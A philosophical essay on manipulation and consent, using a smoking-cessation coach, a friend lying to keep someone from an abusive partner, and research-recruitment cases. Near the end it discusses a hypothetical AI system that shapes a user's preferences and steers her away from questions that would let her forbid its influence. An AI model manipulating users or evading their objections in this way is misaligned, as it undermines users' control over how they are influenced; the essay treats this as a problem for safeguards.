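Whether someone acts against their will can depend on how we describe the action, as a case from Joel Rudinow's 1978 paper shows. A man who wants to get into a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. She sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him. Noggle thinks it seems correct to say that the man manipulated her, although he gave her no false beliefs. She plainly did something she did not want to do. The officer's case is less clear, because he wanted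 to take a suicidal man to hospital and thinks he has done so. He acted against his will only if we describe his action as taking a healthy man to hospital.

### Whose objection is it?

When people object that an influence pushes toward the wrong goal, they may mean any of these things:

- The target rejects the goal.
- The goal is bad for the target.
- The person judging the case dislikes the goal.

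In version C, Ben openly nags Ana to leave her job, and Ana rejects that goal because she wants to keep the job. Suppose the job is making her ill, so leaving would be good for her. Suppose also that her sister has always thought the job beneath Ana and is delighted that Ben is pressing her to leave. Ana still has a complaint against Ben, and her sister's approval doesn't weaken it.

#### Goals the target rejects

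Manipulation cannot be defined as pushing someone toward a goal she rejects, though that is the most natural meaning of pushing "against her will". Rick, the charity worker, openly gives Valerie a moral reason to donate. If she firmly intends to keep her money, he is pushing against her will but not manipulating her. Sometimes we even criticise people for failing to push. Marcia Baron describes a vice opposite to manipulativeness, and one of her examples is failing to try to stop someone from driving home drunk from one's house. The driver wants to go home, so a host who argues with him is opposing what he wants.

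Someone's will is also unclear when she has not thought much about the question. Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, discusses judging influence by what an imagined copy of her would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. Pushing her toward the copy's conclusions would be counsel, and pushing her away from them would be manipulation. He thinks this idea is worth considering, but he has some concerns about it and does not know how to train an AI system to have such an abstract aim.

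In dealings between people, nobody can consult the copy. Ben could claim that, given enough time, Ana would see that her job is wrong for her. She could not prove otherwise, and he could use the same kind of claim to justify pushing her toward almost anything.

#### Goals that are bad for the target

Manipulators often harm their targets, and Noggle accepts that harm makes manipulation worse. But he finds few, if any, philosophers who hold that manipulation is wrong only when and because it does harm. On that view, manipulation that benefits its target would not be wrong.

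The target's will and her welfare are nevertheless connected. In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two objections to manipulation. One is that it fails to respect people's agency and dignity. The other concerns their welfare. People are likely to know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so a manipulator who replaces their choice with his own probably lacks critical information.

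If Sunstein is right, Ana's rejection of a goal is some evidence that the goal is bad for her. This evidence is stronger on some subjects than on others. She almost certainly knows more than Ben about her job, her colleagues and what she could do without, but he may know more about nicotine withdrawal. When the outsider knows better, the argument from welfare loses most of its force, and the objection to pushing against her will has to rest on respect.

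### When the person judging dislikes the goal

Byrnes calls the choice between "counsel" and "manipulation" an emotive conjugation, like the choice between "thrifty" and "stingy". He thinks people's feelings also affect how they see their own motives. They tend to regard a motive they are happy with as part of their free will, and one they are unhappy with as an urge that undermines it.

If so, approval may change how people remember the same events. If Ana is still off cigarettes a year later and glad of it, she may think of quitting as something she decided to do and Ben helped her with. If she has come to resent the effort, she may remember the sessions as something Ben did to her. Byrnes offers this as a description of how people ordinarily think and does not test it.

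#### An experiment on favoured and opposed aims

Some experimental evidence suggests that people judge a method by the aim it serves. In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) asked Americans to judge nudges paired with political aims they were likely to favour or oppose.

In the first and largest of four studies, participants recruited online read about five nudges, such as automatic enrolment and telling people what others do. The researchers randomly paired each nudge with one of five descriptions of its use. Two had aims that appeal to liberals (getting more poor people to claim food stamps and more pupils to take classes on safe sex). Two had aims that appeal to conservatives (getting more high earners to claim tax breaks on capital gains and more pupils to take classes on intelligent design). The fifth mentioned no particular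 aim.

The researchers then told participants to put the example aside and rate the nudge as a general approach to public policy. Participants said how much they supported it, how much they opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative they thought it was. The researchers averaged the six answers into one score.

In the second study, everyone read about automatic enrolment in pension plans. Some participants learned that the Bush administration had enforced the law encouraging it, and others that the Obama administration had. Both statements were true. In the third and fourth studies, officials and mayors answered questions about automatic enrolment that used either a liberal or a conservative aim.

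The table shows, in standard deviations, how far the two versions moved the ratings of people at each end of the political scale. Every shift favours the participants' own side.

| Study | Participants | What differed | Shift among the "very liberal" | Shift among the "very conservative" | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 462 US adults | Liberal or conservative aim | 0.62 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
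| 2 | 355 US adults | Obama or Bush administration | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 107 senior state and local officials | Food stamps or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 48 city mayors | Safe sex or intelligent design | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.079 |

These figures are predictions from a statistical model for people at the extremes, and moderates shifted less. The first study provides the strongest evidence, with a pattern in the expected direction for all five nudges. The second study's result is fragile because it depends on leaving out 73 people who already knew about the pension law. Including them raises the P value from 0.05 to 0.12. The mayors' result misses the usual 0.05 threshold, which is unsurprising with only 48 mayors.

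When the descriptions mentioned no aim or president, liberals and conservatives rated the nudges about equally. This supports the researchers' view that participants were reacting to the aim or the politician rather than the method. General opposition to government interference also mattered, but less. In the first study, ratings of nudges that came with a political example correlated at 0.30 with attitudes to the aim and at −0.10 with libertarian views.

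However, "manipulative" was only one of the six ratings, and the main results concern the combined score. They show that people think worse of a method when they dislike its aim, but they are less direct evidence that people then call it manipulative. The participants were also judging government policy from outside, whereas Ana would be judging something Ben did to her.

Tannenbaum and colleagues describe the effect as a bias, but some of it could be reasonable. A person who sees officials use a nudge for a harmful purpose may expect them to use it for other harmful purposes. That worry is relevant to nudges as a general policy approach, even after setting the example aside.

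The researchers suggest illustrating a nudge with aims from across the political spectrum, so that people can compare them. A similar comparison would help someone judging a coaching relationship from the outside. Suppose Ana's brother, who smokes and sees no harm in it, hears about version A and says that Ben manipulated her. He could ask himself whether he would object to the same early phone calls if Ben were helping her train for a marathon. If he wouldn't, his objection is probably to the goal.

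#### Skwire's objection

Skwire criticizes how the economists Akerlof and Shiller identify manipulation in their book *Phishing for Phools* (2015). On her reading, they infer it when customers' choices seem to them too irrational to have any other explanation. She sees in this "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer".

Skwire attacks circular reasoning. A critic thinks a purchase is foolish and concludes that someone must have manipulated the buyer. The critic then treats the purchase as not really the buyer's own choice, which makes it easier to ignore the buyer's reasons. Noggle does not say whether Skwire is fair to Akerlof and Shiller, but he takes her warning seriously. He writes that it would be unjust to use the idea of protecting people's autonomy to dismiss choices we disagree with or do not understand.

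Her objection applies even to a critic who feels no contempt. Someone with kind motives could make the same inference about Ana if she took up smoking again. A surprising choice can still be a reason to find out what happened. If a cautious man suddenly gives his savings to a new acquaintance, his family should ask how it came about, and they may learn that the acquaintance lied to him. The lie would then support the charge of manipulation.

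### Keeping Tonya to her decision

Tonya's decision to leave an abusive partner is a hard case for the goal test because the goal is so clearly good. When Tonya wavers, her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic. Noggle does not specify which one, so we can suppose it is a lie.

#### Example – Tonya wavers

Tonya leaves her partner after thinking about it for months. Two weeks later she is lonely and tempted to go back. Irving falsely tells her that their friends have agreed to cut off contact with her if she does. She is frightened of losing them and stays away.

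Tonya decided to leave, leaving is good for her, and nearly everyone who hears the story will approve. Only her present temptation conflicts with leaving. Under the goal test, Irving manipulates her only if that temptation counts as her will. Yet he invented a threat from her friends and used her fear of it to control what she did.

#### Renzo's argument

Massimo Renzo argues that such an act still imposes an end on Tonya. In his 2025 account, which Noggle discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manipulator uses a person's own reasoning for the manipulator's ends. The manipulator interferes with the person's efforts to respond to the reasons she has, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

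In the example, Tonya acts for the wrong reason. Her partner's abuse is an excellent reason to stay away, but she stays away because of a threat her friends never made. She still weighs her options and decides, and Irving is counting on her to do so.

Renzo argues that Irving uses her for an end of his own, even though Irving wants only what she wants. That end is to make sure she achieves her goal. By pursuing it in this way, he does not treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue the goal. Someone who manipulates a person for her own good can make her happiness his end, but, as Renzo writes, speaking as the manipulator, "I am still imposing my end on you."

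#### The reply that Irving supports her choice

Tonya made the decision herself, and going back would undo it. Noggle points out that Irving's lie might therefore seem to support her autonomy. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only when it undermines autonomy could conclude that Irving did nothing wrong. A more cautious defender could say that he undermined her autonomy for an evening but strengthened it overall. On this view, an honest method would have been better because it would have avoided the brief loss, but the larger gain justified the lie. People who think it wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even for the sake of that person's autonomy will not accept this defense.

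How good the reply is depends on why Tonya was wavering. If she was lonely but still believed she should stay away, Irving helped her act on her own judgement. If she had begun to reconsider, he prevented her from reaching a new decision, and her earlier one, however good, did not give him the authority to do that. His lie also made it harder for her to find out whether she had really changed her mind, which weakens any defence that he would have stopped if she had.

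Irving could instead have reminded her of what her partner did, or sat with her until the evening was over. He would have wanted the same outcome just as much, and she would have been responding to her real situation. So Renzo's objection must be to how Irving pursued his goal for her, not to his having one, and it would apply to the lie no matter how much she agreed with the goal.

Greenspan distinguishes a manipulated person's own complaint from a more general objection to manipulative tactics, which concerns the quality of human interactions, at least where something serious is at stake. Tonya's own complaint may be weak if she is grateful to be out of the relationship, but the general objection would remain. Greenspan also notes that we more often endorse some manipulation between people who are close, as when someone cheers up a friend, but Irving's lie goes well beyond that.

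Views differ on whether manipulating someone for their own benefit always leaves something to regret. *Manipulation and the ethics of generative AI*, an interview published by the Dutch university TU Delft, discusses a health app that manipulates someone into keeping to an exercise plan. The interviewee thinks that good effects can justify this but that it is "never morally neutral", and would prefer to get the same effects without manipulation. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, denies that manipulation in itself always counts against an act, because no objectionable feature, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. The two positions need not conflict over Tonya, because Irving deceived her and Cohen can object to that without objecting to all manipulation.

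The goal still makes a great difference to how badly Irving behaved. Suppose the partner's brother tells Tonya the opposite lie, that her friends will abandon her unless she goes back. He uses the same method and plays on the same fear, but he behaves far worse because he is working against her decision and sending her back into danger.

### What the goal adds to versions B and C

In version B, Ben secretly gets Ana's friends to shame her into giving up cigarettes. Goodin's test applies to him only if Ana's will covers the means as well as the goal. It is also unclear whether Whitfield's definition applies. Ben thinks Ana wants to stop smoking, but on a particular evening he may also think she wants a cigarette, and he is trying to change that desire by a method he could deny. Barnhill's definition gives a clearer answer. If the shaming leaves Ana more ashamed than she has reason to be, and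 shame of that kind is typically bad for people, Ben manipulates her even though it helps her to stop.

Ana rejects the goal only in version C, yet none of the three definitions that mention the goal clearly applies to it. Goodin's test requires deception, and Ben does not deceive her about the job. Whitfield's definition does not apply because Ben's intentions are too obvious to deny. And a person can give in to nagging without acquiring the faulty beliefs, desires or emotions in Barnhill's definition. Under the simple goal test, version C is manipulation, but so is Rick's honest appeal to Valerie.

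The goal is more useful for explaining what pressure does to someone. If Ana resigns just to stop Ben's nagging, while still believing she should keep her job, Ben has manipulated her by the standard of Noggle's Mistake Account. To distinguish this from equally persistent nagging about cigarettes, we need to know what she thinks of each goal.

The goal also affects how Ben can defend himself. In version B, he can say he was working toward the result Ana had asked for, which makes his conduct less serious but doesn't excuse the secrecy. In version C, he would have to argue that leaving the job is good for her, and she is probably the better judge of that. If he secretly recruited her friends to speak badly of her job, he could claim neither an agreed goal nor openness. Goodin's and Whitfield's definitions would then both apply, and so would Barnhill's if the friends gave her false beliefs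 that were likely to harm her interests.

Even if Ana ignores the nagging and keeps her job, she can reasonably tell Ben to stop. She hired him to help her give up smoking, and her job was never part of the arrangement.

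## What consent permits

Ana's agreement with Ben allows him to ring her every morning and tell her bluntly that she is making excuses. A stranger who did the same would be harassing her. Her agreement therefore makes a moral difference, but it doesn't cover everything he might do to improve her health, and some agreements don't count at all.

### Consent as the waiver of a claim

People have claims against one another, such as a claim not to be lied to or pestered at home. Someone who consents waives one of these claims, usually against a particular person and for a particular purpose. When Ana agrees to the morning calls, she waives her claim to be left alone at that hour, so Ben no longer wrongs her by calling.

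Healey (2016) observes in *The Power of Consent* that everyday morality and the law both assume people can waive their claims by consenting, often without explaining in detail why this works. On a popular view, people's rights are based on their interests. Healey argues that interests can also explain why consent matters. Ana has an interest in a quiet morning, but also in deciding who may disturb it. If she could not waive her claim, her quiet would be protected, but she would lose the help she wants.

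A person can waive a claim without approving of what follows. Ana can agree to the calls while suspecting they are a waste of money. Her agreement removes only her own complaint, so if the phone wakes her neighbour, the neighbour can still object. She also has to express her agreement somehow. Even if she privately wishes somebody would bully her out of smoking, Ben has no permission to do so until she tells him.

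Philosophers disagree about whether consent alone decides if one person infringes another's rights. The most common account, according to the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, is that an intrusion infringes a person's rights when she has not consented to it. A rival account is that it infringes her rights when it goes against her interests. Vallentyne proposes a hybrid, in which the answer depends on whether she validly consented or refused, what she would have said if asked, and how the intrusion affects her interests.

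Suppose Ana has never agreed to calls at work, and Ben rings her there to warn her that the chemist has sold her contaminated nicotine patches. If only actual consent matters, he has infringed her right to be left alone at work. On the hybrid account, it can also matter that she would have wanted the call.

### What makes consent valid

Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, list five conditions for valid informed consent. They have medical research in mind, but the conditions suit coaching too:

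- Competence. The person is capable of making her own decisions.
- Disclosure. The other party gives her certain information.
- Understanding. She grasps certain facts about what she is agreeing to.
- Voluntariness. The decision is her own.
- Expression. She indicates that she consents.

Disclosure requires a researcher to tell the person at least whatever he has good reason to think could settle her decision, though he need not tell her everything. Understanding requires at least that she know which acts she is consenting to. If Ana thinks "intensive support" means a weekly text message, her signature does not cover a call every morning.

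Voluntariness is harder to define, because almost everyone decides under some influence. Faden and Beauchamp place influences on a spectrum of control, and hold that a decision is autonomous only if nobody else substantially controls it. Mandava and Millum object that this does not show which kinds of manipulation control a person to that degree, and they look to coercion for a criterion. A threat to splash someone's shoes with water does not control that person. But we do not hold a cashier responsible for handing over money to a robber who threatens to shoot him, because he had no reasonable alternative. By the same standard, consent is not voluntary when the person has no reasonable alternative to giving it.

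Ana's consent easily meets this standard in most circumstances. Her doctor may disapprove of her smoking and her employer may offer a bonus to staff who quit, but she can put up with the disapproval and do without the bonus. It would be different if her employer threatened to dismiss her unless she signed up with Ben, and she had no prospect of other work.

The list doesn't address where a person's wishes came from. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes someone who offers another person an ornament because of her self-denying preferences. The essay suggests that taking it may be wrong even if she endorses those preferences on reflection.

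### Goal, method and secrecy

Clients and coaches rarely write down everything their agreement allows. Separating three things Ana might agree to helps clarify the scope of her consent.

#### Example – What Ana might say to Ben

- The goal: "Help me to stop smoking."
- The method: "Ring me every morning and don't accept excuses. You can also ask my friends to have a word with me."
- Not being told at the time: "Don't tell me when you've spoken to them."

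If Ana agrees only to the goal, Ben may use the methods anybody would expect of a coach, such as advice, encouragement and questions about how her week went. Those methods don't include recruiting her friends, as he does in version B.

If she also agrees to the method, she agrees to it only for that goal, so her consent doesn't cover the nagging in version C, even if it sounds exactly like the nagging she asked for.

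Even then, Ana might expect Ben to tell her that he has spoken to her friends. If he doesn't, she will think the next friend's criticism is spontaneous. He needs separate permission to leave her with that impression. If she gives it, she has asked for the same conversations that made version B a betrayal. They are also less hidden than before, because she knows who may be influencing her, how and why, although she doesn't know whether it is happening on a given evening.

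Much consent is unspoken, and people easily exaggerate what it covers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle describes a man on a crowded subway train, on his way to a job interview, who bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Noggle is answering the argument that nudges are harmless because some influence on people's choices is unavoidable, but the case also illustrates the limits of unspoken consent. Passengers who board a crowded train accept that others will jostle them, but not that someone may deliberately push them off. Similarly, someone who hires a coach accepts that his mood will sometimes affect her, but this does not permit him to fake disappointment.

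Patricia Greenspan suggests that immoral manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, and that these terms vary with the kind of relationship. Coaching has an advantage over friendship here, because coach and client can discuss the terms before they start.

### Gibert's argument from rights

How consent could make manipulation acceptable depends on what makes manipulation wrong. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) argues against what she calls the Reasoning View, the claim that manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences a person's reasoning about what to do.

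Her evidence is a set of cases in which one person makes another reason worse and, she thinks, does nothing wrong. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, an unpublished reply to her, describes several of them:

- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters. After seeing the price of a suit, he is willing to pay more for a sweater.
- A lawyer chooses an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man, to win over the jury.
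- A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, so that he starts taking bad risks.

If these people do nothing wrong, then worse reasoning cannot be what makes manipulation wrong. Gibert proposes instead that manipulation is wrong if and only if it infringes one of the target's other rights, specifically a right against interference. People sometimes call these "autonomy rights", but in her view they are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

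Gibert's view explains why consent can remove the wrong, since people can waive their rights. In version B, Ben may infringe Ana's right not to be misled about why her friends are speaking to her. He may also infringe her right to keep her smoking problem private. If she has waived both rights and he infringes no others, he does nothing wrong, even if people still disagree about whether to call it manipulation.

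Consent is harder to explain on the Reasoning View. Suppose Ben makes Ana far more afraid of cancer than the facts justify. The fear distorts her thinking equally whether or not she asked him to do it, so if the distortion is what makes his conduct wrong, her request should make no difference. A defender could reply that the wrong is distorting someone's reasoning without permission. Mandava and Millum seem to have this in mind when they object that one kind of manipulator makes a person's decision-making less rational "without his consent". But if permission removes the wrong, the wrong looks very much like the infringement of a right.

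On Gibert's view, if Tonya had asked Irving in advance to manipulate her, her request would remove the objection to his tactics rather than merely outweigh it, as long as he stayed within what she asked for.

#### Objections to Gibert's view

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibert has to show that every clear case of wrongful manipulation violates a right. She also needs independent grounds for those rights, so that she isn't inventing a new one for each difficult case.

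Parmer presses this objection with an example that Gibert discusses. Molly and Sue are friends, and both are interested in Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert suggests that this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer replies that Gibert has no general theory of rights against interference to support this. Such a theory would have to prohibit misleading people while permitting manipulation as such, which Parmer thinks would be extremely difficult.

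Parmer also argues that Gibert needs to explain why people often complain "you manipulated me" as though the manipulation were itself the wrong. If Gibert is right, they are always slightly mistaken, because the real wrong is something else, such as misleading them.

Parmer finds several of the supposedly harmless cases morally controversial. People argue about the ethics of courtroom tactics and hard bargaining. Even where manipulation is permissible, this need not show that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Parmer thinks the conventions of competitive activities can exempt manipulation that would otherwise be wrong. Gibert also describes a negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity, and points out that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology. Parmer answers that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either,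 although locking people up is normally wrong.

Parmer's account could treat Ana's consent as an exemption of the same sort. Accepting a right against manipulation itself would also give that result. Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, thinks it is time to recognise such a moral right, and compares some manipulators to thieves. Ana could presumably waive this right like any other, just as borrowing a bicycle with the owner's permission isn't theft. Gibert's explanation of consent therefore doesn't require her more controversial claim that only other rights are at stake.

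Massimo Renzo, who has criticised Gibert's view, objects to the manipulator's use of another person's reasoning. This seems to leave little room for consent, because a manipulator can use someone's reasoning as a tool just as effectively with permission as without it. But his complaint about well-meant manipulation, such as Irving's, is that it denies people the choice of whether and how to pursue their goals. That complaint is much weaker if Ana chose both the goal and the method, including the secrecy, because Ben is then pursuing her goal in the way she decided on.

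Renzo could still object that on the evening itself Ana acts on a reason Ben manufactured. Someone who thinks this wrongs her despite her permission has to explain why she may not decide for herself, in advance, how she would like to be helped.

### What people would accept

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that our duty not to manipulate or deceive one another has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy. She argues that manipulation usually relies on a person's choice rather than taking it away. She also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulative influence, because manipulation and deception are common throughout human relationships and are often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is people falling in love, who tend to hide their nerves and show themselves at their best. Someone who refused to put up with any of this might never be courted.

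Noggle suggests some replies. A person with false beliefs can still choose, but she is less able to achieve the goals she has chosen, which is plausibly a loss of autonomy. A defender of autonomy can also accept that people would agree to flirtation but deny that flirtation is wrongful manipulation.

Whoever is right about this, Buss's argument does not give Ben permission to use the method. Ben can only predict that Ana would accept it, and she has not waived anything just because she might say yes if asked. He is also badly placed to make that prediction, because he already wants to use the method. If he could have asked her and chose not to, he may well have expected her to refuse.

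Guesses about what someone would accept are more useful when asking her is impossible or would defeat the purpose. An unconscious patient cannot answer, and asking a friend whether she would like a surprise party spoils the surprise. A coach can usually ask in advance, as Ben can when he asks Ana in January about a method he might use in March.

### Deception agreed to in advance

Placebo researchers have a similar problem. A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill. To measure how much pain relief comes from expecting relief, researchers may want participants to believe that a sugar pill is a painkiller, and they can't create that belief by telling the whole truth.

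Authorised deception is one solution. Before anyone enrols, the researchers say that they will misdescribe some part of the study and explain the deception afterwards. Participants then agree to be deceived without knowing how. If the warning makes them so suspicious that they don't feel the expected relief, the researchers no longer have a reason to deceive them.

Mandava and Millum write that a researcher may not lie about a treatment's expected side effects to increase enrolment. They say it is debated whether researchers may ever deceive participants about a study's methods or purpose. A general warning seems to help with deception about methods or purpose, but not with lies about side effects.

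#### Example – Anne buys a bicycle

Bill sells Anne a bicycle and tells her it is in perfect shape. On her first ride, the brakes fail. Anne thought she was agreeing to buy a working bicycle, and Bill knew it didn't work.

In another version of the story, Bill tells Anne, "One thing I've told you about this bicycle is false, and I'll tell you which after you've paid." He has not tricked her into believing that everything he says is true, but she would be foolish to buy the bicycle, because the false statement could be about the brakes. If a mechanic she trusts then inspects the bicycle and confirms that it is safe and worth the money, she could reasonably accept the deal. When she learns that Bill lied about the year it was made, she may be amused.

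In research, an ethics committee can check that participants have an accurate account of the risks. Participants can then consent to being deceived within limits they know, even though they don't know what the deception will be.

Ana could make this kind of agreement with Ben. She might let him exaggerate a little to get her past a bad evening, as long as he admits it at their monthly review. The agreement wouldn't allow him to lie about the safe dose of a nicotine patch. However, she has no committee checking what he does, and she may begin to doubt everything he tells her, including true warnings. Both are good reasons for a coaching client to allow less deception than a research participant might.

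### Agreements that bind a later self

Some people want an agreement that will hold even if they later object. To quit smoking, for example, Ana might make a deposit contract with Ben and give him €500 in January. If a nicotine test in July shows that she has stopped, he returns the money. Otherwise, he gives it to charity.

Out of context, "stop smoking or lose €500" looks like coercion, which Mandava and Millum define as proposing to make someone worse off unless she complies. They add that coercion disrespects a person's autonomy if the coercer has no right to control her decision by changing her options in that way. Ana gave Ben that right when she handed over the money. The pressure is also open. If she is tempted in May, she knows what smoking could cost her and who arranged it.

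Self-binding psychiatric directives go much further. Someone with bipolar disorder may know from experience that mania changes her judgement. While she is well, she writes a directive asking clinicians to treat her at the first signs of an episode, even if she refuses then. This raises the same problem of an earlier decision conflicting with a later one, although she has agreed to treatment that clinicians may have to impose by force, not to manipulation.

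#### Whose word counts when the person says stop?

People can normally withdraw consent at any time. A patient who agreed last month to an operation may still change his mind on the morning of the operation. If Ana tells Ben in March to stop ringing, her signature from January is not by itself a good reason for him to continue.

The reason for following a psychiatric directive over a later refusal is competence. If an episode has left the person unable to make her own decisions, she is not competent to refuse treatment, just as she would not be competent to consent to it. The directive is then probably the best guide to her wishes. It is much less clear what clinicians should do if she is unwell but can still decide. Someone also has to judge whether she can, and she may insist that their judgment is wrong.

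A craving does not make Ana incompetent; she may be bad-tempered at seven in the morning, but she knows what she is saying. Ben's best argument is that in January she predicted she would say "leave me alone" and told him not to treat it as a withdrawal of consent. People who play-fight sometimes make a similar arrangement, in which "stop" is part of the game and another word ends it. This is acceptable only if the other word always works. Ana likewise needs a way to end the calls that Ben will respect without argument, such as a written message that she sends again the next day.

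Her reasons matter as well. She was planning for cigarette cravings when she made the agreement. But if her mother has fallen seriously ill and she can't cope with being scolded, Ben should stop, because she didn't have that situation in mind when she agreed.

The amount of freedom the agreement leaves her also matters. Under the deposit contract, Ana can smoke whenever she likes and accept the loss of €500, whereas a patient in hospital under her own directive can't leave just by forfeiting money. Agreements that are harder to escape need stronger reasons and better evidence that the person understood what she was arranging.

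Secret methods make consent harder to withdraw, because a person can't stop something she doesn't know is happening. If Ana has agreed that Ben may recruit her friends without telling her when, she may later change her mind and not realise there is anything to stop. Ben can agree an end date with her, or ask from time to time whether he still has her permission, which he can do without revealing what he has done so far.

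If Tonya had asked Irving to lie to her whenever she wavered, the problem would be worse, because his lie would work just as well if she had genuinely changed her mind.

### The exchange under Byrnes's post

The two commenters on Byrnes's post who disagreed about consent also differed over how well people can foresee their own later views. The one who thought that consent turns manipulation into coaching objected to the idea that the distinction is hopeless, and thought that people can sometimes work out which kinds of manipulation they would later approve of and agree to those beforehand. But this commenter was wary of guessing any further about what someone would want, because this risks assuming that minds are similar across people and over time.

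The other commenter, who saw consent as only a prediction, asked whether such clear cases are common. This commenter wrote that the number of clients who later feel manipulated is "not almost zero", even excluding organisations that most people would call cults. The commenter gave no figures, but the general point is hard to dispute.

Consent to coaching usually involves a prediction about how the coaching will go and a waiver of objections to it, and either can fail without the other. Suppose Ben makes the morning calls exactly as agreed, and Ana comes to hate them. Her prediction was wrong, but Ben did not wrong her by calling. Now suppose she feels manipulated because Ben imitated her father's voice to frighten her. She never agreed to that, so her complaint is that he went beyond what she consented to. We can't tell from her regret alone which of these happened, but it is a good reason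 to find out.

The second commenter's point is more troubling for vague agreements. If Ana tells Ben to do "whatever it takes", she has named no method she could later hold him to. She is relying almost entirely on her estimate of his character, and if she has misjudged him, her consent gives her little protection. A coach given such broad permission should probably ask the client to be more specific.

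One way to settle these disputes would be to ask what Ana would want if she knew more and had longer to think. AI researchers call one version of this idea "coherent extrapolated volition". The second commenter accepted that it would separate help from manipulation if it were well defined, but doubted that it is, because people have contradictory desires that longer thought would not make consistent. The commenter also thought that people's present consent would not be a good predictor of what they would end up wanting.

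Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter suggested a more practical safeguard for AI systems, in which the user keeps the right to object. She tells the system not to influence her in any way she would consider manipulation, and to report doubtful cases. In the commenter's example, a system that likes pink ponies tells the user that it plans to keep presenting futures with ponies in an attractive light, and she can then allow or forbid this.

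The reply was that a user might, after the system had influenced her, approve of influence she would earlier have called severe manipulation. A clever system might also steer her away from asking the question that would lead her to forbid the influence. This weakens the safeguard, but it still protects the user as long as her standards and curiosity remain intact. Ben, a human coach, has a smaller opportunity of the same kind, because he chooses when to ask Ana to renew her permission and how to describe the method.

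### Consent obtained by manipulation

Ben may also have manipulated Ana into hiring him. Mandava and Millum begin with a medical version of this problem. Dr Khan is struggling to recruit patients for a trial of a new drug for high blood pressure. A colleague advises him to keep patients waiting and have a nurse show them into his office, as though seeing him were a privilege. The colleague also suggests that he sit behind his desk in a white coat and ask them himself, because patients don't like to say no to doctors.

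Mandava and Millum think only deceptive manipulation makes consent invalid. They distinguish it from motivational manipulation, which makes people act on desires they would reject on reflection, and from circumstantial manipulation, which wrongfully changes people's options.

| Kind of manipulation | Original example | How Ben might do it | Is the consent valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Bill lies about the condition of his bicycle | He falsely tells Ana that nine in ten of his clients stop smoking | No |
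| Motivational | A Hare Krishna member gives a passer-by a flower, then asks for a donation | He gives her a present so that she will feel mean if she doesn't sign up | Yes |
| Circumstantial | Peter invites John to an expensive dinner and "forgets" his wallet | He invites her to a free lunch, where he asks her to sign up in front of her colleagues | Yes |

Deception typically spoils consent because the person lacks the relevant facts and so doesn't understand what she is agreeing to. The passer-by with the flower, by contrast, knows that she is giving money and where it is going, and she could walk on. The tactic can still work even if she knows why she was given the flower.

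Circumstantial manipulation may also involve a lie, but the lie only gets the person into the situation. John would not have gone to dinner if he had known about the wallet. Once the bill arrives, he understands his choice and may reasonably decide to pay.

Circumstantial manipulation can be hard to distinguish from ordinary tact. Mandava and Millum describe a man who will give to charity only when his colleagues are watching, because he wants to keep his reputation for generosity. They think it isn't manipulative to ask him for a donation in the break room if he happens to be there, but it would be manipulative to lure him there with a false promise of free cake.

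The test for voluntariness is demanding because it comes from cases in which a person acts under serious threat, so it is doubtful whether it protects people who find refusal unusually hard. Dr Khan's patients can decline without anything bad happening to them, but some may be so deferential that they could hardly bring themselves to say no. Whether such a patient had a reasonable alternative depends on whether we consider only the options available to him or also his ability to take them.

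Valid consent can still be wrongly obtained. Mandava and Millum hold that all three kinds of manipulation disrespect autonomy and always count against an act. Motivational and circumstantial manipulation can be permissible in research, but only if the outcome is good enough and there is no ethically better way to obtain consent. A valuable trial that could not otherwise find enough participants might qualify.

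Ben would find it very hard to make the same case. He could have described his coaching plainly and let Ana think about it for a week. If he used the gift or the lunch to get her signature instead, he still has her permission to make the morning calls, but she can fairly complain about how he got it. He should tell her what he did and ask again whether she wants to go on.

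## Undisclosed aims, payments and identities

If Ben lies about his success rate to get Ana to hire him, her consent is invalid from the start. In version D he doesn't lie about this, but he doesn't tell her that he earns a commission on the products he recommends. The commission is a hidden extra, meaning an undisclosed aim, payment, method or identity added to the help a person agreed to.

Ben need not tell Ana that he became a coach because he hated office work, or that he is saving his fees for a boat. If every undisclosed fact made consent invalid, hardly anybody could consent to anything, because nobody discloses everything. Much of the philosophical debate about which facts matter concerns people who lie to get sex, but its arguments also apply to coaching, and they use examples about dogs, skis and charity collections.

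### Deal breakers

Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, argues that lying to someone to get them to have sex is seriously wrong if the truth would have been a deal breaker, because the other person has then not validly consented. This includes lies about one's job or natural hair colour, which many people think are only a minor wrong. A deal breaker is a feature that would have made the other person unwilling to go ahead, all things considered, and not just one they would have disliked. Someone who starts a conversation by pretending to admire a stranger's umbrella has probably not hidden a deal breaker, even if the conversation eventually leads to sex.

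#### Example – Aisha's dog

Aisha asks a friend whether she can leave her dog in his flat. The dog is a Chihuahua, a breed she knows he hates, so she tells him it is a Great Dane, and he gives her the key. When he comes home and finds the Chihuahua, she points out that he agreed to let her dog in.

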